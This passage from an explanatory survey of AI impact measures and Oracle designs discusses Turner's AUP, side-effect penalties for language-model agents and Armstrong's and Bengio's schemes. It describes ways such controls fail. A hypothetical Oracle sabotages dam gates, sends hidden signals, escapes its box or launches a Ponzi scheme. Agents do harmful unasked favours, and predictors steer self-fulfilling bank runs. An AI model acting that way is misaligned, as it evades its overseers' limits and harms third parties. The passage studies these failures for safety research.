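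Turner later wrote that Shah's three conditions were about right. He also suspected, with low confidence, that designers might have to settle for small effects, prescribe a description of the world, or make assumptions about values. He saw AUP as a way to get small good effects without prescribing the description or making the assumptions.

The house example involves the same trade-off on a small scale. Suppose the resident has asked the robot to repaint the walls and would be distraught to lose the study. The designers want a limit on impact that allows the repainting but prevents the loss of the study.

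| Measure | Repaint ten walls | Lock the study | Can a limit separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed variables | 10 | 1 | No |
| Weighted count | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| AUP, five rooms | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| AUP, ten room-and-colour states | 2.00 | 0.25 | No |
| Relative reachability, five rooms | 0 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Relative reachability, ten room-and-colour states | 0.36 | 0.09 | No |

The measures that work either leave out colour or give the study door a large weight, so whoever set them up had to know that the resident cares more about rooms than paint. Turner could answer that losing a study isn't a catastrophe, and that a measure meant to prevent catastrophes needn't make such fine distinctions. That is fair, but it abandons the aim of preventing everyday side effects, such as broken vases, which most of the experiments were about.

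In the house, locking the study changes one variable but matters 20 to the resident, so the number of changed variables isn't the upper bound on important impact that Yudkowsky hoped for. If every change counts as 20, the bound holds. Repainting then scores 200, while locking the study and taking the key score 20 each. But any limit low enough to prevent locking the study then prevents every other act except waiting. A loose bound avoids Shah's first two faults but has the third. Shah's objection leaves open whether a tighter bound exists, and Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens doesn't settle it.

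Turner had a good reason for wanting to keep values out of impact measures. Designers need an impact measure mainly in case they have got the values wrong, and a measure built on the same mistaken account would fail at the same time. But a measure can include just some information about values. A list of the rooms people use is much easier to get right than a complete account of what they want, and its errors needn't match those in the task reward.

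### Cost, competition and usefulness

One grant-maker who recommended funding Turner's research said publicly that he did not expect work on impact measures to make much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner then asked other researchers why they were pessimistic and offered some reasons himself.

Some of his reasons were that a penalty takes time to implement and computing power to run, and that training takes longer if designers start with a strict penalty and relax it slowly. In SafeLife, preparing AUP's single auxiliary goal added 28 per cent to the steps the agent spent training on its task. A developer might accept that increase for one goal in a small grid, but nobody knows the figure for a system that acts in the real world.

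Any such drawback matters more when developers compete, because customers have a reason to leave a company whose agents are slower and more timid, and the company has a reason to weaken the penalty. Turner pointed out that impact measures would matter most in a world where people can build powerful AI but can't align it. In that world, the first developer to allow too much impact or drop the penalty could cause the catastrophe that everyone else had avoided. Any safety measure that puts developers at a disadvantage would have the same problem, so this is more a reason for rules that bind all developers than a reason to abandon impact penalties.

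A more specific objection is that the danger may not come from a single large impact. On this view, AI systems will make the world change faster and become harder to understand, until people depend on AI for every decision and can no longer choose their future. People would want AI to help them escape this situation by negotiating agreements, improving institutions and designing safer systems. These are also large changes, and it isn't obvious in what sense the bad future has more impact than the one people want.

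Turner answered that a limit on each agent would slow the whole process, as long as many agents together had no more impact than the sum of their limits. But if each agent is allowed to cause a thousandth of a catastrophe, a million agents are allowed to cause a thousand catastrophes. The limit would have to shrink as the number of agents grew, and no single developer controls that number. The example of the two AIs that back each other up shows that the measured total can also be far below the real one. Turner's answer therefore works better for a few powerful systems than for gradual drift.

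Critics also doubt that a penalty defined without reference to human values would measure anything people care about. In the real world, a random goal might depend mostly on the positions of air molecules, in which case AUP would mostly preserve the agent's ability to arrange air. The network that compressed the agent's observations in SafeLife partly addresses this problem by making the auxiliary goal depend on what the agent can observe. But an agent that can't detect air molecules may also fail to detect a poisonous gas.

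Some researchers who doubt that anyone will deploy an impact penalty still value the research. One compared an impact measure to politeness, which would be part of how a well-aligned system behaved but wouldn't help anyone align it. He or she still thought work on relative reachability had been useful because it showed how much a measure depends on the choice of description. Turner hoped the research would explain why gaining power helps with so many goals, which would be useful to know even if no system ever had an impact penalty.

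### Side-effect penalties in language-model agents

Language-model agents write text, edit files and call software tools, so they can cause side effects in ordinary offices. Recent work on these agents uses the form of an impact penalty more often than it uses either definition of impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, for example, keeps the form of AUP but replaces the attainable utilities with other scores.

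*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that cause harm by repeatedly improving their results on an imperfect goal. For example, an agent that rewrites tweets to attract more engagement may make them steadily more toxic. The paper starts from the familiar formula of task reward minus side effects, but its system never calculates the side-effect term. Instead, the language model first writes three to five constraints, such as "do not delete protected files". It then generates several candidate answers or plans, combines and alters them, and a second model selects one that is safe and effective. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the system stops.

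With the method, toxicity grew in 37 per cent of GPT-4's tweet-writing runs, compared with 76 per cent without it. In simulated tasks with tools, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 22 to 7 per cent and the helpfulness rating barely changed. However, a simple instruction to put safety before the task worked better on the tweets for two of the four models. All four models are now old, and the tool-use results depend on other language models' judgements of what is unsafe. The method returns to listing what the system must not do, although the model now writes the list. Impact penalties were meant to make such lists unnecessary, and the method uses neither meaning of impact.

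*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty for harming a third party. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have separate tasks in a shared codebase. Alice needs a change to a file that only Bob may edit. She is supposed to send her request to a reviewer, but the reviewer is unavailable. Bob often makes the change for her, although nobody has told him to help and he gains nothing from it. In some tasks, the obvious way to make the change breaks a service belonging to an absent team, even though there is a safe way to make it.

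Choudhury and colleagues call a favour harmful if the absent team's tests fail and undoing the favour makes them pass again. When they penalised such favours, the share of favours that were harmful fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, and the share of tasks in which Bob did a favour fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. They also tried two kinds of feedback, one listing the files that had been edited when something broke and one identifying the code at fault. Each condition had 200 tasks.

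| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Feedback listing edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Feedback identifying the code at fault | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, while safe ones rose by 20, so it changed how Bob helped more than whether he helped. The more precise feedback prevented almost as much harm as the penalty did and left more safe favours. In a separate test, telling the agents to edit only what their own tasks required stopped the favours altogether. But Alice can rarely finish without Bob's change, so this rule achieves safety by preventing useful work.

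These results come from one model, GPT-6 Luna, with 20 runs in each condition. In the main experiments, which had no penalty, its harmful share was 50 per cent after safe warm-up tasks and 25 per cent after warm-up tasks in which the obvious change would have broken something. Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever did a harmful favour after either kind of warm-up. An agent's earlier experience and the choice of model can therefore matter at least as much as the penalty.

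Harm here means a fall in the absent team's score as things stand, so the favour would count as harmful even if the team could repair the service in a minute. The penalty therefore measures neither what the team is able to do nor how far the code has changed, since a one-line edit can do more harm than a long one. The penalty works because somebody had already written tests of what the team needed. It has the first of Shah's three faults, dependence on human values, but in software that dependence often adds little work because such tests already exist.

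*Small agents should know what their tools do* is closer to using impact as an alarm. Each tool in its simulated office is labeled by whether it only computes something, reads information, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. Before an irreversible action, the agent must describe its plan and wait for the user to confirm. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it, even though the only change to the sender's mailbox is a new message.

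That distinction resembles the ability reading, since it depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Each tool also declares which records it reads and writes, which resembles the distance reading's list of changed variables. But nobody calculates impact from the distinction or the declarations. A person labels each tool in advance, so deleting a lunch reminder needs the same confirmation as deleting a board meeting.

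On the main test, an untrained model with four billion parameters deleted things or sent messages without confirmation 94 times. Models trained on examples of good behaviour learned to ask first when using familiar tools, but asked much less often with new ones. They had never seen the labels and had apparently learned to associate confirmation with particular tool names. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. Also training the models to avoid specific bad actions gave no improvement over training on good examples alone.

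## Using impact measures in an Oracle

An Oracle takes in a question, works on it inside a sealed machine (its box) and returns an answer. It is the most natural case for the distance reading because nothing outside the box should change except through the answer. Its designers can compare the world with one that has no Oracle in it and count almost any difference that doesn't come through the answer as unwanted. This is harder for an agent that edits files or sends emails, because its designers have to work out which of its many changes belong to the job.

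It is hard to decide whether an impact penalty should exempt the effects of an Oracle's answer. People ask questions because they intend to act on the answers, so a useful answer changes the world, perhaps enormously. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats this influence as the reason for consulting an Oracle, not as a defect. A penalty that covers these effects gives the Oracle a reason to produce answers nobody can use, but if the effects are exempt, the Oracle can do harm through its choice of words without penalty.

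### The same message from a noise source

In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong imagines a comet heading for Earth and a giant laser on the Moon that could vaporise it if anyone knew exactly where to aim. A superintelligent AI can work out the coordinates. It has a private room and plenty of tools, and after an hour the operators overwrite its memory and shake the room vigorously. Armstrong wants the AI to supply the coordinates, do nothing else and turn itself off.

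As in his other designs, an unreliable start signal determines whether the AI runs. This time, however, there is a second source of messages. If the signal fails, the output wire picks up random fluctuations in a noisy gas, and these type out a message instead. The AI then compares two worlds that contain the same message, one in which the AI wrote it and one in which the gas did. Whatever the message causes happens in both worlds and cancels out. What remains is anything the AI did by another route, such as the example Yudkowsky gives of a radio signal sent out of the box. Armstrong and Levinstein adapt their maximum formula accordingly:

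R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

Here O is the message, X is the event that the start signal arrives, and V is a set of values for the listed variables.

The gas will almost never type a sensible message. As with the start signal, the tiny probability isn't a problem in itself, but it makes other explanations for the message more likely. Suppose the message has 20 digits, so the gas types it once in 10²⁰ attempts, and there is one chance in 10¹² that something other than the start signal, perhaps a cosmic ray, turned the AI on and the AI typed the message. If the signal failed and the right message still arrived, the AI is 100 million times more likely than the gas to have written it. The comparison world, which is supposed to have no running AI, would then almost certainly contain one. Armstrong therefore specifies that the gas typed the message in the comparison world, and he credits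 Daniel Dewey with spotting the problem.

As a small example of the comparison, suppose the operators of a dam ask an Oracle whether to open the gates. They open the gates with probability 0.9 after a YES and never after a NO. If the Oracle is off, the noise source outputs YES half the time, so the gates open with probability 0.45. The list has only one variable, whether the gates open.

| What the Oracle does | Chance that the gates open | Impact compared with noise in general | Impact compared with the same message from noise |
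|---|---|---|---|
| Answers YES | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Answers NO | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Answers YES and sends a hidden signal that makes the gates certain to open | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Answers YES and makes the gates jam half the time | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

Both plain answers score 0.45 when compared with noise in general, and the Oracle can reduce its score to zero only by sabotaging the gates. The sabotage is another case of offsetting, because it cancels the effect of the Oracle's own advice. Matching the message removes the reason for sabotage, because both plain answers then score zero, while the hidden signal and the sabotage are penalised.

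The matched measure detects side channels but does not count the effects of the message itself. A YES still scores zero even if opening the gates floods a town. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this and warn that the output can still be very dangerous. Armstrong describes the result as an AI with no back channels rather than one with reduced impact.

The designers therefore have to make the message safe in another way, such as by allowing only coordinates. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* doubted that they could always find a limit loose enough to allow a useful answer but tight enough to stop the AI from steering the future through its message. Dividing a problem among several Oracles may not help, because their short answers could together form one long, dangerous message. Armstrong suggests reducing the penalty for effects through the output instead of removing it, but that would still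 penalize useful answers to some extent.

The same commenter objected that Armstrong's test checks for traces of the AI in a slice of the world 50 years later, so the AI could act without restraint for 49 years and spend the last one undoing the effects. Armstrong replied that the AI would also have to replace the light that had already left the solar system. He agreed that the slice could cover a long period instead of a moment, and suggested giving the test more precise data about places far from Earth, where an AI would find it hardest to remove its traces.

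### Matching the result instead of the message

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a comparison that partly accounts for the message's effects. An AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random device picks one if the AI is off. Later the owners announce whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. The AI now compares worlds with the same announcement instead of worlds with the same message. It compares the world in which its advice succeeded with the world in which a random pick succeeded by luck.

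The random pick succeeds one time in a thousand, so the second world is unusual but not bizarre. The measure does not penalize good advice for succeeding, but it would penalize advice that succeeded by ruining the other 999 companies, because lucky picks hardly ever coincide with such a disaster. The AI therefore raises the chance of a result that people might have reached anyway.

This works less well for questions that a random message would almost never answer, such as how to cure cancer. A world in which a random message did contain a cure might be so strange that resembling it wouldn't be reassuring. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want success without the AI to be reasonably likely.

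### The sneeze and the hurricane

Yudkowsky had raised a different objection in 2012, in an online exchange about Armstrong's first proposal, which did not exempt the Oracle's message from the impact measure. In his example, someone asks an Oracle whether a computer program ever halts. The Oracle answers YES, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The Oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can, because that brings the world closer to what it would have been without the Oracle.

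Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that Armstrong's approach would produce a very useful system, but he thought this objection failed because the penalty depends on forecasts, and a sneeze hardly changes the forecast of a hurricane. He compared the weather to a result that depends on whether the number of events that happen, out of a million, is odd or even. Changing one event always changes the result, but it changes the forecaster's probability much only if the forecaster knows nearly all the others. If the forecaster is 99 per cent sure about each of 1,000 other events, changing one shifts the probability by about two parts in a billion.

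Another participant replied with an example of an effect that an Oracle could predict. The program's halting proves a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Yudkowsky suggested a smaller case, in which the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner and the Oracle goes to great lengths to reunite them. Chaos doesn't make effects like these unpredictable. The Oracle also can't avoid them by staying silent, because the researchers may infer from its silence that their question was important.

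Christiano's other reply also covers predictable effects. The penalty applies only to differences outside the box during the next hour. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except a small register that holds the answer, which they read once the hour is over. The sneeze, the theorem and the break-up happen after the penalized hour, so the Oracle has no reason to prevent or reverse them.

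Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure then added any safety. The design already seemed safe because the AI cared only about the next hour, could output only a few bits and was about to be destroyed. Christiano answered with the example of an AI whose task is to make a reward signal likely within the hour. Without the impact penalty, it might break out and kill everyone to secure the signal. The penalty deters this, and he described it as a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its box. He doubted that anyone could define "the box" or "the next hour" precisely enough for an AI, or stop it from choosing a malicious answer. The AI could also send out helpers that waited an hour before acting, although he thought it would struggle to do so without some predictable effect during that hour.

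Armstrong's matched comparison deals with the sneeze more directly. If the gas had typed the same YES, the person would still have sneezed and Florida would have survived, so destroying Florida would be a large departure from that baseline. The comparison also runs for decades, so a hidden device that opened the dam's gates after 61 minutes would still count. But the AI has to forecast much further ahead and imagine a much less likely event.

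### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong came to see exempting a channel as a kind of cheating. In *high impact from low impact*, published in April 2015, he tried to get a large, desired effect from AIs whose messages count towards the penalty. In the example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. One AI, which Armstrong and Levinstein call Alice, supplies the x-coordinate, and another, Bob, supplies the y-coordinate. Each calculates its impact on the assumption that the other's output is scrambled.

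Suppose a random coordinate is right one time in a thousand. If both are random, the laser hits the asteroid once in a million shots. On Alice's assumption, giving the right x-coordinate raises this to one in a thousand, so she measures an impact of about 0.001. Bob measures the same. Together they make a hit certain, and a single AI supplying both coordinates would have measured an impact of nearly 1. Each AI can measure almost no impact even though their combined impact is large, which was a problem with the two car-painting AIs but is deliberate in this design.

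Armstrong intends Alice to calculate as if Bob's output were scrambled, whatever she actually believes, so the design doesn't depend on fooling her. Some commenters thought it did, and objected that a superintelligence would surely guess that the other coordinate was on its way. On why the design uses two coordinates at all, Armstrong replied that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact" is hard to define, while low impact and a fixed false assumption are each easier to define, and the design combines them.

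The false assumption that the laser will miss creates another problem, because Alice then also assumes that the asteroid will hit and needn't count any harm that would come later. One commenter imagined her starting a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware and taking money only from people who wouldn't ask for it back before the asteroid hit.

Armstrong himself found what he called a critical flaw and described it eleven days later in *high impact from low impact continued*. Alice could build a robot that supplies the right coordinate if Bob's output is scrambled and does something terrible if it isn't. Because she assumes the output is scrambled, she would count the robot as harmless. Armstrong proposed also requiring that a superintelligence studying Alice's output be unable to work out that Bob's status affected it. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the design fails if the AIs can move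 around and see each other working, because each then has to explain away what it observes.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the example gives little reason to use the method. If the designers have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to an AI that only does mathematics. If they want the AI to work out the physics, even "the correct x-coordinate" may be dangerous, because the AI may find a way they hadn't considered for the number to affect the world. One reply was that the asteroid only illustrates how two uncoordinated AIs might work together. That is fair, but the danger Kosoy describes would affect other examples too, since Alice's assumption about Bob covers only one of the ways her output might affect the world.

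A further variation handles yes-or-no questions. The dam's operators choose a second question, an unimportant puzzle that is too hard for people and equally likely to have either answer. Alice tells them whether the dam question and the puzzle have the same answer, and Bob tells them the answer to the puzzle. Together the two replies give the answer about the dam, but each AI assumes that the other's reply is a coin toss. On that assumption, the gates open with probability 0.45 whatever Alice says, so her impact is zero. This has an advantage over an exempt channel, through which an Oracle with a hidden goal of opening the gates could answer YES without penalty. As long as Alice reasons from her assumption, she has no way to influence the gates with her reply.

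### What an answer lets people do

The usual form of AUP, the penalty for changing attainable utilities, would measure the Oracle's own abilities, which has some use. If an answer persuaded the operators to connect the Oracle to the internet, the Oracle could pursue almost any goal more effectively, and AUP would penalise that gain. The matched comparison would not count the persuasion, because the same words from the gas would also have persuaded the operators, but it would count whatever the Oracle then did online.

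Designers can learn more about an Oracle's effect on the people who question it by measuring what those people are able to achieve. Suppose the resident of the house has five goals, one for being in each room, and the cellar now has a lock with 10,000 possible codes. If the resident tries one code per step, with a discount factor of 0.9, their attainable utility for the cellar is about 0.0009. If an Oracle reveals the code, this rises to 0.9. Suppose a different answer would lead the resident to turn a knob that permanently seals the study. Their attainable utility for the study would then fall from 0.9 to 0.

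| What the Oracle does | Same message from noise | AUP, resident's abilities | Losses only, resident's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the code | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gives an answer that leads the resident to seal the study | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reveals the code and secretly seals the study | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

AUP gives the helpful and harmful answers the same score because it penalises gains in what can be achieved as much as losses. Penalising gains made sense for a machine that could gain by disabling its off-switch, but an Oracle's users want to gain. Counting only the users' losses flags only the harmful answer, which the matched comparison can't do.

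A measure that counts only losses also has gaps. Instructions for making a poison increase what the asker can do, while somebody else suffers the loss. The designers would have to measure the abilities of everyone the answer might affect and predict what the asker will do with it. The dam has the same problem on a larger scale, because opening the gates may give farmers water but destroy a town's houses. The measure must also use what people can actually do, not what they believe they can do, or the Oracle could lower its penalty by falsely reassuring them.

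### Predictions that make themselves true

An Oracle can cause harm through its answers even if its only goal is to be correct. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the thing it is about. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how such a prediction can make itself either false or true. Rubi and Johannes, who worked together on an AI safety research programme, give the example of a trusted Oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted. Since either prediction would be correct, something other than accuracy has to determine which one the Oracle makes.

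An Oracle rewarded only for accuracy may choose a harmful prediction. Suppose it has to announce the chance of a run on a bank. If it announces less than 50 per cent, the real chance is 10 per cent. If it announces 50 per cent or more, depositors panic and the real chance is 99 per cent. Announcing either 10 or 99 per cent would therefore be accurate. But if the designers score the Oracle by squared error, its expected error is 0.09 for announcing 10 per cent and about 0.01 for announcing 99 per cent, because a near certainty is easier to predict. An Oracle that takes account of its own influence will announce 99 per cent, which will almost certainly cause a run.

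The matched comparison would not deter this, because the same announcement from a noise source would cause the same panic. A measure of people's losses would deter it if the measure included the depositors' losses.

An Oracle could exploit its influence even if nobody trained it to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a model might search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Or a model trained on historical data, where its predictions couldn't affect anything, might behave unexpectedly once they can. The paper's remedy is a zero-sum contest between predictors, in which one can gain only what another loses. Making the bank run more predictable helps every predictor equally, so none has an incentive to do it.

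Another remedy is a counterfactual Oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. During training, the operators occasionally hide an answer until the outcome is known, and they update the model only then. This kind of Oracle is also useful for warnings. Suppose people in a town will probably die in a flood unless a warning makes them leave. Predicting many deaths would make people leave, and predicting few would make them stay, so either prediction would turn out false. A counterfactual Oracle predicts how many would die if nobody saw its answer, which is what the town needs to know.

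Rubi and Johannes explain how the influence can return. Operators who really want an answer may rephrase a question whose answer was hidden and ask it again, so the training data come from a world where people have seen the answer. The influence can also return when there are several Oracles. Suppose two companies each have a counterfactual Oracle, and both Oracles announce a 99 per cent chance of a bank run. Each prediction assumes that the Oracle's own announcement is hidden, but depositors would still see the other one, so 99 per cent is the correct answer for both. If an Oracle instead makes predictions about a world without itself, it may predict that people there would build another Oracle and ask that one.

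Rubi and Johannes would prefer a "consequence-blind" Oracle, one that never considers its own influence when it chooses a prediction. They don't expect ordinary training to produce one, and they know of no way to make it more likely. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* tries to remove the choice instead. Its Oracle answers with a set of values, and one variant treats all the self-fulfilling values equally, so for the bank it could not favour 99 over 10. If the prediction has no influence on the outcome, the set contains only the usual single number.

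### Predictors without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would form theories about the world and use them to calculate the probabilities of answers. It would have no persistent goals and, according to the proposal, no awareness of its own situation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop its central component, the Predictor, in mathematical detail. The Predictor forecasts the effects of its own answers, but they want to prevent it from choosing answers in order to bring about those effects.

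They hope to achieve this through the training data and the training rule. The data separate facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe enters the data as evidence that the company made the statement, not as proof that the product is safe. The training rule forbids rewarding or selecting a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Later events can enter the data for a future Predictor, but only as further observations to explain.

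Bengio and colleagues express the second idea as a symmetry. Suppose a number moves one step up or down at a time, and the probabilities the Predictor announces affect which way it goes. If upward and downward futures are mirror images, a Predictor with no stake in the outcome must treat them alike, so it can't push the number towards 5 from both sides unless it also pushes it towards −5. It could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some kinds of steering.

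When announcing an answer would affect whether it is true, the Predictor calculates what would happen if each value were announced. Separate code then chooses among the values that would remain accurate. For the bank, people could write a rule that prefers 10 to 99. Rubi and Johannes had hoped to avoid such a choice, because Oracles were supposed to avoid problems like deciding which future is better for people. But keeping the code separate does let people inspect the rule.

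The code also acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the system answers and if it abstains. It withholds the answer if answering raises the predicted log-odds of the harm by more than a threshold. For example, with natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, it withholds an answer that multiplies the predicted odds of a flood by more than about 2.7. The guardrail resembles an impact measure with an inaction baseline, except that people name the harm in advance. Unlike Armstrong's matched comparison, it counts the message's effects.

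| Chance of a flood if the system abstains | Chance if it answers | Difference | Increase in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.70 | released |
| 1% | 10% | 0.09 | 2.40 | withheld |
| 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.85 | released |

The last answer adds the most flooding but still passes. Log-odds are useful when the harm is a very rare catastrophe, because they are sensitive to increases in small probabilities. Where the harm is already likely, designers would need a lower threshold or an additional limit on the plain difference in probability.

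The guardrail fails if the Predictor underestimates harm, so Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that does so dangerously. They group possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective and prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrations. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small but don't measure either, and nearly all the reassurance depends on them.

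Bengio and colleagues' argument that R is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, such as hiding a long plot from the guardrail. It doesn't cover a flood that follows from one mistaken YES, errors caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or several Predictors that influence one another. Rubi and Johannes found that self-fulfilling predictions return in that last case. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the program that separates facts from claims must do, but they don't provide the program. Their work is therefore a design whose proof depends on conditions that still need testing.

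*AI Safety* also describes using such a Predictor to supervise an AI agent. For example, if the agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the system installs the patch only if the forecasts stay within fixed safety limits. Although the Predictor still only answers questions, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the system as a whole may be an agent and that their proof doesn't cover its safety.
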